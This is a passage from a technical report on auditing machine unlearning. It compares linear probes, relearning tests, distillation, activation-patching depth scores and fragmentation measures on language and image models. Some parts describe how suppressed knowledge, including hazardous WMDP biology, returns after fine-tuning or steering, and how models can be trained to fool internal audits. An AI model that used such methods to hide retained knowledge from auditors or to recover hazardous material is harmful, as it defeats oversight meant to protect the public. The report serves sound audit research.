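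PGA also reduced recitation. On Pythia-70M, the log-probability of the memorised texts fell by 3.25 per token, making each token about 26 times less likely. Deleting the probe's direction had barely affected recitation, so this drop probably comes from other changes the training made. On Mistral-7B, the log-probability of the memorised texts fell by 2.63 per token, 3.6 times the drop on ordinary text. The drop on ordinary text was therefore about 0.73 per token, which roughly doubles the model's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error.

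Repeated projection did far more damage to their smallest model, a toy transformer with 0.8 million weights and activations of 128 numbers. They first edited its weights to suppress nine memorised codes, and the probe still scored 100%. Deleting 30 probe directions at every depth then lowered the score to 65.6%, but raised perplexity from 1.9 to 8.7.

### Accuracy below chance

After PGA, the probe often scored far below 50%. An earlier version of the paper treated this as an especially deep collapse of the memorisation signal, and as an advantage over methods that only bring a probe down to chance. According to the latest version, the signal has been reversed, and an auditor who quotes the raw score would wrongly record it as erased.

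The latest version is right about the raw score. If a two-way probe is right 20% of the time, flipping its answers makes it right 80% of the time. When the two classes are equally common, the probe's answers carry at least about 0.28 bits per case, by the formula used earlier for the WHO's founding year. Only a probe that is right 50% of the time may carry no information. The table applies the same formula to the four models that Rupa and Andy tested.

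| Model | Raw accuracy | Accuracy when flipped | Information per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer, last layer | 18.9% | 81.1% | 0.30 bits |
| Pythia-70M, last layer | 10.7% | 89.3% | 0.51 bits |
| GPT-2 Medium, layer 21 | 6.1% | 93.9% | 0.67 bits |
| Mistral-7B, layers 24 and 28 | 41.7% | 58.3% | 0.02 bits |

For GPT-2 Medium, the researchers deleted two directions while the model ran, without retraining it. Of the four, Mistral-7B has the least successful erasure when measured by raw accuracy but the most successful when measured by information, at least for a linear probe at those two layers.

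Flipping also changes which method looks best. On the toy model, PGA's raw accuracies from the input to the last layer were 65.0%, 55.0%, 29.4%, 22.2% and 18.9%. The earlier version compared the highest of these, 65.0%, favourably with the 69.4% left by a simpler method that pulls the whole activations of each pair together. But PGA's 18.9% becomes 81.1% when flipped, while the simpler method's highest score stays at 69.4%. The same problem affects a check in the earlier version, in which six probes scored at most 66.1% on the edited toy model, because one of them had scored 15% at the last layer, which is 85% when flipped.

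To avoid this mistake, Rupa and Andy now report whichever is higher, a probe's accuracy or its accuracy when flipped. This makes noise look like signal, because a useless probe that happens to score 40% counts as 60%, so they compare the result with probes trained on shuffled labels. On Pythia-70M, with its small set of texts, the 95th percentile of the shuffled runs' best flipped-or-unflipped score over layers 2 to 6 was 92.9%, so a score of 90% on that measure would be no evidence that a signal survived. PGA scored 100% in the main comparison, which is above that threshold.

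Even a flipped score of 100% may say little about memorisation, because leaving out one pair at a time can produce it by arithmetic alone. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the activations of the two texts in pair $i$, and suppose the edit has made the class means equal, so that the differences add up to zero. The pairs that remain when pair $j$ is left out then add up to

$$\sum_{i\ne j} d_i = -\,d_j .$$

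A probe that points along the average difference of the other pairs therefore points opposite to the difference for pair $j$, so it scores the paraphrase above the memorised text. If its threshold lies between the two scores, it misclassifies both. This could happen for every pair even if the differences came only from the wording, since any two texts produce different activations. So equal means, which guarantee that a probe fitted and scored on the same texts is useless, can give an accuracy of 0% in a leave-one-out test.

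Rupa and Andy's probes are not simple averages, and PGA does not force the differences to cancel exactly, so this may explain only part of the low scores. A fairer test would fit the probe on some memorised texts, fix its sign, and score it on memorised texts that were not used in the edit. Another test would apply the same edit to pairs of paraphrases, neither of which the model has memorised. If the probe scored below chance there too, the reversal would not be a sign of surviving memorisation.

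The version of PGA that targets averages over all tokens provides better evidence. With that version, a linear probe came close to chance while a non-linear one still reached 79%. Ravfogel and colleagues had found the same kind of gap in word embeddings six years earlier.

### One gradient step

Rupa and Andy also tested how quickly a suppressed secret returns when someone trains the model on the secret itself. They used the toy transformer and counted a secret as recovered once the model gave it a probability above 90%.

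| Part of the model edited | Training steps until recovery |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrix | 1 |
| Embedding | 2 |
| MLP | 3 |
| Value matrix and MLP | 3 |

The value matrix determines what an attention head passes on from the tokens it reads. After the researchers edited it to stop the model from reciting the secret, a linear probe still scored 100%. The table does not include PGA, so it gives no evidence about whether an edit that defeats the probe also makes relearning harder.

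The difference between one step and two means little. The unedited model had never lost the secret and was above the threshold from the start, so its two steps don't measure recovery. The earlier version also reported a run in which a model with a similar edit needed five steps and the unedited model needed one. Rupa and Andy argue that a secret that returns in one step was never removed. This is plausible, but the training text contains the secret, and the comparison doesn't include a model that had learned the same kind of sentence but not this secret.

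Training on other text, by contrast, did not bring the secret back. The researchers fine-tuned the model with the edited value matrix for 50 steps on background sentences that did not contain the secret, and the secret's probability stayed below 0.3%. In a model with random weights, it stayed below 1.6%. The linear probe's perfect score on the edited model therefore did not mean that unrelated training would restore the secret. With RMU, the suppressed answers returned after training on ten unrelated examples, even though probes had found almost nothing.

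## Control cases: knowledge a probe still finds, and knowledge never learned

To interpret a probe's score, an auditor needs to compare it with the same probe's scores on other models. Testing a model known to have kept the knowledge shows whether the probe can detect it at all. The auditor also needs a baseline score from a model that never learned the knowledge, which most of the studies described so far lacked.

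### Harry Potter trivia

In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat forget the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned it on text in which generic content replaced names and details from the series. GPT-4 then graded the model's continuations of Harry Potter passages by how much knowledge of the books they revealed. This "familiarity" score was 77% lower than the original model's.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the model further with 1,239 trivia questions written by GPT-4, each with a right and a wrong answer. The wrong answers had an easy version and a hard version, which was more plausible and closer to the books. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token to pick the right answer. On the easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the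 original. Both models' probes were also more accurate than the original model's own answers. On the hard questions, the unlearned model's probes were only slightly less accurate than the original's.

However, the model still showed most of its knowledge of the books when it answered the trivia questions itself. It did nearly as well as the original model on two-option questions, and better on questions that asked for a short written answer. The familiarity score rises when a model produces names from the books, which the fine-tuning had taught this model to avoid, but a two-option question needs only the letter A or B. The probe results therefore matched the model's trivia answers, and only the familiarity score suggested that it had forgotten the books.

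Lynch and colleagues had no control model trained without Harry Potter. On the easy questions, a probe could learn to choose whichever answer sounds more like a story about wizards, which may be why the probe beat the original model's own answers. This shortcut is less useful on the hard questions, so the probe's results there are better evidence of real knowledge.

They also fine-tuned the model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about 10% of the series, which brought its familiarity close to the original's. This is weaker evidence, because those sentences are full of the names that raise the familiarity score. To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, later avoided this problem by changing only the prompts. They got details of the books out of supposedly unlearned models by adding automatically generated endings.

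### Deprecated code

A library function is *deprecated* when its developers advise against using it, often because they plan to remove it. Models that learned from older code may keep suggesting such functions. *Suppression is not Deletion*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested four ways of making code models with about seven billion weights unlearn this habit, including ordinary fine-tuning and gradient ascent with a retain loss. At every stage of unlearning, linear probes distinguished deprecated from current usage about as well as they did in the base model. A little fine-tuning then brought the deprecated usage back, in two families of models and for two libraries.

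The probe result alone does not show that unlearning failed. A model may avoid deprecated functions by recognising them, so a probe could still distinguish them from current ones even after successful unlearning. The model's return to deprecated functions after fine-tuning is better evidence, but it is weaker if the fine-tuning data contained deprecated calls, which could have retaught the model some of this usage. Giving the same fine-tuning to a model that had never seen the old library versions would show how much the data could teach.

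### Why these activations stayed readable

The training target probably explains much of the difference from RMU. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, notes that suppression can act on a model's input, its hidden state or its output scores. Eldan and Russinovich trained their model to write different words. The training loss can fall once the last steps of the computation favour those words, even if earlier layers still work out the old answer. RMU instead scrambles the activations before the model works out an answer.

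*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows suppression near the output in a small artificial network. The network's output units use a ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a unit scores 3 when a feature is present and 1 when it is absent. If unlearning lowers the unit's bias by 5, the scores become −2 and −4, and both outputs are 0. A probe that reads the scores before the ReLU can still tell the two cases apart perfectly, and putting the old bias back restores the output. In the experiments, restoring one bias brought the feature back only partially, and it failed when the network's internal representation had been free to adapt during unlearning. *Hidden not Deleted* does not claim that language models behave the same way.

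However, an output loss does not guarantee that probes can still read the middle layers. ELM also uses an output loss, but it changed only early layers of Zephyr-7B, and linear probes then found almost nothing at any layer.

### Hiding a class by changing only the last layer

In image classification, researchers can make a model that certainly retains knowledge its outputs no longer show. Gao and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and applied seven unlearning methods to the last layer alone. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to almost zero, while accuracy on the other nine stayed above 93%. The activations before the last layer were unchanged, so a new linear probe on them would do as well as on the original network.

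They also prove how such a solution can arise. Let $\mu_k$ be the average last-layer activation for photographs of class $k$, scaled to length one. In a network trained for long enough, the activations of each class gather around its average, the averages of the $K$ classes lie as far apart as possible, and the output weights for each class point towards its average. Suppose unlearning raises the prediction loss on class $k$ without moving any of these averages. Up to a positive scale factor for the other classes, the output weights then become

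$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad w_i = \alpha\,\mu_i + \beta\,\mu_k \quad (i \ne k),$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1. A photograph of class $k$ has activation $\mu_k$. Its score for its own class is $-(1-\gamma)$, and its score for every other class is $\beta - \alpha/(K-1)$. With ten classes, $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, these scores are −0.8 and 0. The network never chooses the right class, although nothing about its activations has changed.

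### A class the network never saw

Image classifiers are also small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set. The retrained network can't correctly label images of the missing class, because its training data didn't include that label. But a linear probe is trained on labelled photographs of every class, and it needs only activations that separate the missing class from the others. A network trained to recognise birds, ships and trucks may produce such activations for aeroplanes too.

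The table shows probe accuracy on one forgotten class in three experiments by Gao and colleagues. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. The unlearned networks' own outputs were all less than 4% accurate on the forgotten class.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 60.8% |
| Retrained without the class | 77.4% | 85.2% | 46.4% |
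| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 58.0% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 55.6% |
| UNSIR | 85.3% | 73.6% | 61.2% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.0% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 58.0% |
| SVD | 61.8% | 67.0% | 60.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the right baseline for a probe is thus 77.4%, its accuracy on a retrained network that never saw the class, rather than 10%. After unlearning with random labels, the probe's accuracy was still above that baseline by 91% of the gap between the retrained and original networks, which is good evidence that the class was still there. SCRUB's 74.8% is slightly below the baseline, though it would look like a failure if compared with 10%. On CIFAR-100, the probe scored higher on the retrained network than on the original or any of the unlearned networks, so it gives no evidence that any method left knowledge of that class behind.

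Accuracy on the forgotten class also ignores false alarms. On the retrained CIFAR-10 network, the probe scored 90.5% on the other nine classes, compared with 94.7% for the network's own output, so it was probably assigning some of their photographs to the new class. (A probe that called every photograph an aeroplane would get 100% of the aeroplanes right.)

The baseline falls when removing the forget set leaves fewer related classes. When the network was retrained without three CIFAR-10 classes instead of one, the probe scored 67.3% on the missing classes. It scored 60.9% on CIFAR-100 with ten classes missing, and 30.4% on Tiny-ImageNet with 20 missing. The gap between the unlearned and retrained networks was much wider on Tiny-ImageNet, where the probe scored 55% to 64% on the unlearned networks.

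Gao and colleagues proposed a remedy that ties each class's output weights to its average activation, so that changing the last layer alone can't hide the class. They state that networks unlearned this way consistently have lower probe scores than the retrained network. Their results show this for some settings, but on CIFAR-10 two of the five versions scored about 85%, above the retrained network's 77.4%. The remedy lowered UNSIR's probe score to 31.2%, so its activations separated the class less well than those of a network that had never seen it. This weaker separation may reduce what an attacker can recover, but it has the drawback of distinguishing the unlearned network from a retrained one.

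### The same test with a different baseline

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) ran a similar probe on CIFAR-10, again using ResNet-18, with aeroplanes as the forgotten class. The probe scored 98.2% on the original network, 45.1% on a retrained one, and between 46.0% and 83.4% on seven unlearned networks.

Yong and colleagues' baseline is 32 points lower than Gao and colleagues', although neither network had ever seen the class. One likely reason is that they trained their probe for only ten passes at a low learning rate, which gave it less time to learn a class that the network has no category for. An auditor therefore has to measure the baseline with the same probe, trained in the same way, on a model without the knowledge, rather than take it from someone else's paper.

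They also fine-tuned some of the networks on five photographs of aeroplanes and counted how many passes each network needed to recognise at least 90% of the aeroplanes in the test set.

| Network | Probe on aeroplanes | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 45.1% | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
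| SSD | 70.2% | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Most of the networks that had never been trained on aeroplanes also reached 90%, so reaching 90% is not evidence that a network kept its old knowledge. SSD and POUR-D reached it sooner and kept far more of their accuracy on the other classes, which suggests that they still had some knowledge of aeroplanes. SCRUB's quick recovery is weak evidence, because by then the network misclassified every photograph of the other classes, presumably as aeroplanes.

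The probe scores did not predict these results well. Amnesiac had the highest probe score in the table but never reached 90%, and SSD and POUR-D had the same probe score but needed different numbers of passes. With three runs per method, the details are uncertain, but the probe and the relearning test seem to measure different things. A probe can use any activations that separate aeroplanes from other pictures, while relearning depends on how easily training can connect those activations to the output.

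SCRUB's probe score is also less reassuring than it looks, because a network can match the retrained baseline on a probe and still differ from retrained networks in other ways. The researchers compared networks using a similarity measure called CKA, which is 1 when two networks arrange the same photographs in the same way. Pairs of retrained networks averaged 0.80 on aeroplanes, and nearly all fell between about 0.78 and 0.84. SCRUB's similarity to them was 0.52.

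### Photographs that came back without being shown

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, used a stricter test, in which the recovered knowledge can't come from the probe's labels or the relearning examples. They made ResNet-18 networks unlearn individual photographs instead of a whole class. For the forget set, they picked 500 photographs, 10% of the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. These were unusual ones that a network has trouble recognising unless it has trained on them.

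After unlearning, accuracy on these photographs was about 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised it to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods. The network retrained without the 500 photographs also scored about 50%, but stayed there after the same fine-tuning. So neither general practice with aeroplanes nor repair of a damaged network can explain the rise. The unlearned networks must have kept information about those particular photographs.

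The unusual photographs were essential. With typical aeroplanes, the unlearned and retrained networks behaved alike, because a network can recognise those without having been trained on them. Deeb and Roger chose dates and birthdays for the same reason, and their model that had never learned the birthdays served the same purpose as the retrained network.

Among the methods tested, those that had moved the weights further from the original network resisted this recovery better. Another good predictor of resistance was whether the loss rises along a straight line between the original and unlearned weights. Siddiqui and colleagues used these findings to design much more resistant methods, which push the weights away from their starting point. But distance alone does not prove that the information is gone, because the weights can move far in directions unrelated to the forget set.

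### Language models that never read the hazardous text

Retraining a large language model for every audit would be far too expensive, but in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch to study the hazardous biology in WMDP. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data and scored about 50% on the biology questions. For the others, the researchers first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list of hazardous topics. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main part of training, including many harmless ones.

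In one attack, the filtered models resisted fine-tuning on the papers in the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as existing methods that work on finished models can withstand. Some knowledge should return in this test because the papers teach the hazardous material directly. Training on Wikipedia articles is therefore a better test for hidden knowledge, and it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The same training quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a relative of RMU that turns the activations on hazardous text away from their original direction.

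The filtered models also show that a multiple-choice score can rise without the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. They therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second test in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models scored higher than the models with circuit breaking on the remaining questions, but no better than chance on the second test.

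One attack optimised a disturbance of the activations on 32 questions, much as Che and colleagues had done in their tampering tests. It was surprisingly effective on the filtered models in the multiple-choice format but failed when the options were not shown together. The researchers suspect that it taught the models a general strategy for multiple-choice questions. They also trained filtered models on biology documents that a language model had filled with deliberate errors, and scores on hazardous biology often rose. If the errors are thorough, such documents can't teach correct answers, so this rise too probably came from cues in the questions.

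Answer length alone is enough to score 46%, which makes NPO's rise to 52.7% on Zephyr-7B, described earlier, much less convincing as evidence of retained knowledge. RMU's recovery to between 61.6% and 64.7% is still well above that level. These comparisons are rough, and a better one would use a filtered model's score on the same questions after the same attack.

O'Brien and colleagues did not probe their models, and left the question of what ignorance looks like inside a network to later research. Their models are public, so an auditor could run the WMDP probe on the unfiltered model, a filtered model, and the unfiltered model after RMU. If the probe scored, say, 35% on the filtered model and 28% after RMU, the lower score would probably mean that RMU had also scrambled the general biology and the cues that help a model guess, not that it had removed the knowledge more thoroughly than filtering.

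The auditor would also have to keep the answers out of the prompt. The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, because filtering keeps facts out of the weights but leaves the model able to read about them. A probe run on such a prompt could find an answer that the model had never learned in training.

### Two models with the same outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built two models that behave alike, although only one had been trained on the forgotten material. They first trained one small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on only the English. The English-only model served as the ideal result of unlearning Korean.

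They then used *distillation*, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce another's output probabilities. With $P$ for the English-only model's predictions and $Q_\theta$ for the student's, training minimises

$$\sum_{t} P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q_\theta(t)},$$

averaged over positions in English and Korean text, where $t$ runs over the possible next tokens. One student started from the weights of the bilingual model and the other from random weights. By the end, both matched the English-only model almost perfectly, on Korean as well as English.

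The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and used the best result for each model at each point in training. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it slowly, at about the same rate as the English-only model. An experiment with arithmetic, in which multiplication and division were the forgotten skills, gave the same result.

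No test of outputs on this kind of text could have distinguished the two students, so the difference in relearning must have come from their weights. The two students would also make a very good test for probes, but Lee and colleagues measured only relearning. If a probe scored the same on both students, its negative result on the first would be a clear example of missed knowledge. If it scored higher on the first, the auditor would know that the probe can detect at least this kind of hiding.

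Getting the English-only model requires retraining from scratch, so the researchers also distilled models that had undergone ordinary unlearning with GradDiff, RMU or MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on the forget set. With all three methods, a student distilled from the unlearned model into random starting weights relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than the unlearned model itself, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

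This works because the student receives none of the teacher's weights. Suppose a fact $Y$ does not appear in the distillation text. It can then reach the student only through the teacher's outputs, so

$$I(Y;\,\theta_{\text{student}}) \le I(Y;\,\text{teacher's outputs}).$$

If unlearning has removed all trace of the fact from the teacher's outputs, the student can't learn it, even if the teacher's weights still hold it. In the experiment, the students read Korean text, but training never rewarded them for predicting the next Korean word correctly. The quality of the unlearning still matters. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction. MaxEnt left it with 1.3% and 80%, and distillation worked better after MaxEnt than after RMU.

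Starting from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model only partly before distilling into it:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N .$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. Larger values of $\alpha$ slowed relearning but required more distillation. At the strongest settings, the small models were about as resistant to relearning as those trained on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation.

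*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later essay by one of the researchers, argues that a network's weights serve many abilities at once, so robust removal requires rebuilding much of the network, which takes a lot of compute. Fine-tuning an unlearned model only has to reconnect machinery that is still there. The essay also warns that damaging the network makes removal possible but does not guarantee it. The combination of CIR and MCU described earlier may be a counterexample to the claim about compute, but its test did not include a model that had never learned the material.

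The evidence for partial damage is weaker on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B and the WMDP questions with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise. The hazardous knowledge returned more slowly, but the model lost about five points on MMLU, and the overall trade-off was no better than that of some other methods. They distilled on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the number used in the model's original training. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the setting they used on the small models, this much distillation did not repair the damage, and the MMLU score stayed at 25%, the level of guessing.

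## What auditors can test besides probes: two methods from 2026

Two methods from 2026 let auditors test an audited model's activations without training a classifier, such as a linear probe, to read answers from them. The first copies the activations into the original model and checks whether its intact layers can still use them. The second measures how consistently the activations change when someone replaces the names in a text. Both produce a single score without changing the audited model's weights.

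### Copying activations into the original model

In *activation patching*, a researcher replaces some of a model's activations during a run with activations from another run. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) used patching and copied back some of the original weights to try to restore answers in unlearned versions of two language models. Lee, Kim and Jo developed patching into a depth score in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026). The score runs from 0, when the knowledge is intact, to 1, when it is as absent as in a model that never learned it.

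The score requires the original model, the unlearned model and a reference model that never trained on the forget set. The researchers took TOFU questions about invented authors and split each answer into an opening, such as "Ji-Yeon Park was born in", and a fact, such as "Seoul, South Korea".

1. Run the original model on the whole text and record the log-probability it gives to each token of the fact.
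2. Run the reference model on the same text. Copy its residual stream after layer $\ell$ into the original model, at the positions that predict the fact, and let the original model finish the computation. The average fall in log-probability is $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_\ell$.
3. Repeat step 2 with the unlearned model in place of the reference model, which gives $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell$.
4. Combine the results from all layers where $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_\ell$ exceeds 0.05:

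$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\text{ref}}_\ell\;\mathrm{clip}\big(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell/\Delta^{\text{ref}}_\ell,\,0,\,1\big)}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\text{ref}}_\ell}.$$

The clip function replaces ratios below 0 with 0 and ratios above 1 with 1. If the unlearned model's activations worsen the original model's prediction as much as the reference model's do, the fact counts as erased at that layer.

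In one example, the fact was "historical fiction", and unlearning had trained the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know". At layer 13, the reference model's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's lowered it by 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The depth score over all layers was 0.209. A similar score based on the logit lens was 0.801, because the lens showed no trace of the fact at several middle layers. The original model's later layers could still use activations that its output step could not read directly.

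Lee and colleagues tested the score on 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, half of them trained on the forgotten authors. For a random pair with one model from each half, the score ranks the two correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the logit lens. A cut-off of 0.77 separated the halves best. The researchers also scored 150 unlearned models made with eight methods. They picked each method's best version by criteria that did not include depth, and only two of those eight versions passed the cut-off.

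The score also depends on the type of question. One model that had learned to say "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but less than 0.05 on every other type, including names and book titles. An auditor who asked only yes-or-no questions would greatly overestimate how much the model had forgotten.

### Does the depth score predict recovery?

Lee and colleagues suggest that a good depth score can replace tests after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning barely changes the score. They trained models on the forget set for one pass and compared the change in each unlearned model's score with the change in the reference model's. The average was 0.900, on a scale where 1 means equal changes. This measures how stable the score is, but not how stable the model's behaviour is. To show that the score predicts recovery, they would need to compare each model's depth before fine-tuning with its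 answers afterwards.

Song and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier internal audits, and they compared a score of their own with recovery after fine-tuning. The score translates middle-layer activations into words, using a linear estimate of what the later layers do, and counts how often the forgotten author's name ranks in the top ten. Models with higher scores before fine-tuning tended to recover faster and more fully, but the scores did not predict which facts would return. Nobody has shown that the depth score can also forecast a model's overall recovery. Song and colleagues also found that models can be trained so that such internal readings no longer distinguish hidden ability from absent ability.

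### Would the depth score reveal scrambled activations?

The depth score has an advantage over a probe on a model like the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, whose later layers mostly fail to compute the answer, because it patches the activations into the original model, whose later layers work. However, the later layers are the same in both models. They fail in the RMU model because their input contains junk, which patching also copies into the original model.

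The result therefore depends on where the scrambling starts. Suppose the models have 16 layers, and the reference model's activations lower the log-probability by 0.5 at layer 8, 1.0 at layer 11 and 1.5 at layer 14, and by almost nothing elsewhere. If unlearning scrambles the activations from layer 5 onwards, the unlearned model's activations lower the log-probability at least as much at all three layers, and the depth score is 1. If the scrambling starts at layer 13, the activations at layers 8 and 11 are intact, so only layer 14 counts and the score is $1.5/3 = 0.5$. Both models may still have every fact in their weights, but the score would show this only for the second.

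The score also fails on the two-weight network described at the start of this report. With $b$ set to zero, the activation $h = abx$ is 0 whatever fact $a$ stores, so the original network cannot recover the fact from it.

In practice, the selected RMU model scored 0.667, below the cut-off of 0.77, so an auditor would have judged the erasure incomplete. On Song and colleagues' score, where 1 is the original model's level and 0 is that of a model that never learned the facts, the median RMU model scored 0.88. RMU evidently did not scramble these models completely. But Lee and colleagues used target layers 5, 10 and 15, and layer 15 is this model's final layer. An edit there leaves most layers intact and is easy to detect, so only the models with target layer 5 are a real test of the problem on Zephyr-7B.

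### Fragmented activations

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a score that needs neither the original model nor a reference model. They take question-answer pairs about one topic and copy each pair with the names replaced, so that Harry Potter becomes Alex Ryden and Hogwarts becomes Crystal Academy. They run the model on both versions, average each version's activations at one layer over all tokens, and subtract the renamed version's average from the original's. They hypothesize that these differences point in similar directions if the model knows the topic and scatter if it doesn't.

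To measure the scatter, they divide the differences into ten groups, average each group and scale the result to length one. With $\hat d_b$ for the direction of group $b$, the score is

$$F = \frac{1}{10\times 9}\sum_{b\neq b'}\lVert \hat d_b-\hat d_{b'}\rVert^2 = 2-2\bar c,$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cosine similarity between groups. A score of 0 means that all ten directions are the same, and 2 means that they are unrelated on average.

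The researchers compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's invented authors on ten language models. Harry Potter had the lower score in every model. At layer 18, the scores were 0.42 for Harry Potter and 1.27 for the invented authors in Llama-3-8B, but 1.12 and 1.15 in Qwen2.5-14B. The average gap at that layer was about 0.61. It was 1.20 at the layer that best separated the two topics, but an auditor could not find that layer without already knowing what the model knows. The researchers also suggest always using the layer 80% of the way through the network, which worked on the nine models they tried it on.

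The choice of topics may explain much of the gap. Most of the Harry Potter questions involve the same few names, so the same replacements recur, and the differences would tend to agree even in a model with no knowledge of the books. The TOFU questions come from a collection about 200 authors, so the replaced name usually changes between questions. A hundred questions about a single invented author would be a fairer comparison. The texts also include the answers, so the model doesn't have to retrieve any facts, and the score may mostly reflect whether it recognises the names.

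### Does fragmentation predict recovery?

Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods, including RMU, NPO and gradient ascent, to three models and three topics. They tried to recover the knowledge by putting examples in the prompt, optimising strings of tokens and steering the activations. In a fourth test, they checked whether the model still treated the forgotten texts as familiar. They did not fine-tune the unlearned models to test recovery.

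Models with higher fragmentation tended to do worse when given examples in the prompt (a rank correlation of −0.51), as one would expect if fragmentation reflects lost knowledge. But the examples changed the number of correct answers by at most three out of 25, so there was little recovery to predict. Fragmentation had almost no correlation with the other three tests. A related measure of scatter had a correlation of +0.48 with steering, so more scattered models tended to be easier to attack that way. An auditor who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore can't tell whether a high reading means a model is more or less resistant.

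Peleg and colleagues compared their scores with measures from *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026), which track how far activations have moved from the original model's. Each set of measures predicted some attacks better than the other.

Their RMU results do not show that the score can detect hidden knowledge. The table lists fragmentation and the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

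| Model and topic | Fragmentation, original | Fragmentation, after RMU | Overlap, original | Overlap, after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, Harry Potter | 0.507 | 0.509 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3-8B, Harry Potter | 0.594 | 0.595 | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3-8B, Star Wars | 0.529 | 0.538 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Star Wars | 0.557 | 0.860 | 0.098 | 0.093 |

On the two Llama models, fragmentation stayed the same, as it should if knowledge is hidden, but the answers did not get worse either, so RMU had probably suppressed very little. On Qwen2.5-7B, the fragmentation score moved towards the result expected for ignorance, although the answers had hardly changed.

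If RMU did scramble the activations as it does on Zephyr-7B, the scrambling alone could make the score low. If the real names trigger the junk vector and the replacement names don't, every difference contains that vector. Averaging the differences over a group of texts keeps the junk vector at full length and shrinks whatever is unrelated from one text to the next. If the junk vector is then twice as long as the rest of each group's average, the cosine similarity between groups is 0.8 and the score is $2 - 2\times 0.8 = 0.4$, about the same as for Harry Potter in Llama-3-8B. An auditor would conclude that the model knows the topic, even if the weights had lost every fact about it.

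### What each test requires

The tests differ in what an auditor must get from the developer.

| Test | Activations | Changes to weights | Other models | Data | Computing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts | No | No | Original, as a check | Questions with answers | One run per question and prompt |
| Linear probe | Yes | No | Original, as a check | Many questions with answers | One run per question, plus a small fit |
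| Depth score | Yes | No | Original and reference | Answers with the fact marked | One run per question and layer |
| Fragmentation | Yes | No | None | Questions and answers with replaceable names | Two runs per question |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | No | Yes | Original and reference, for comparison | Unrelated text, and questions with answers | One training run per setting |
| Retraining on some of the facts | No | Yes | Original and reference, for comparison | Independent facts with answers | One training run per setting |

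The depth score takes little computing time. Once the reference model's results are available, scoring another model on one graphics card takes 19 seconds for a model with one billion weights and about three minutes for one with eight billion. Getting a reference model is much harder. An auditor without one can skip step 2 and average the falls in log-probability from step 3. This average ranked the 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full score did (rank correlation 0.994), but it provides no cut-off for judging a single model.

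Auditors may also have trouble getting the original model, because it still has the knowledge that the developer wants to withhold from others. The developer could keep the model and run the auditors' tests on it. This would also work for fine-tuning, which auditors can request without seeing the weights.

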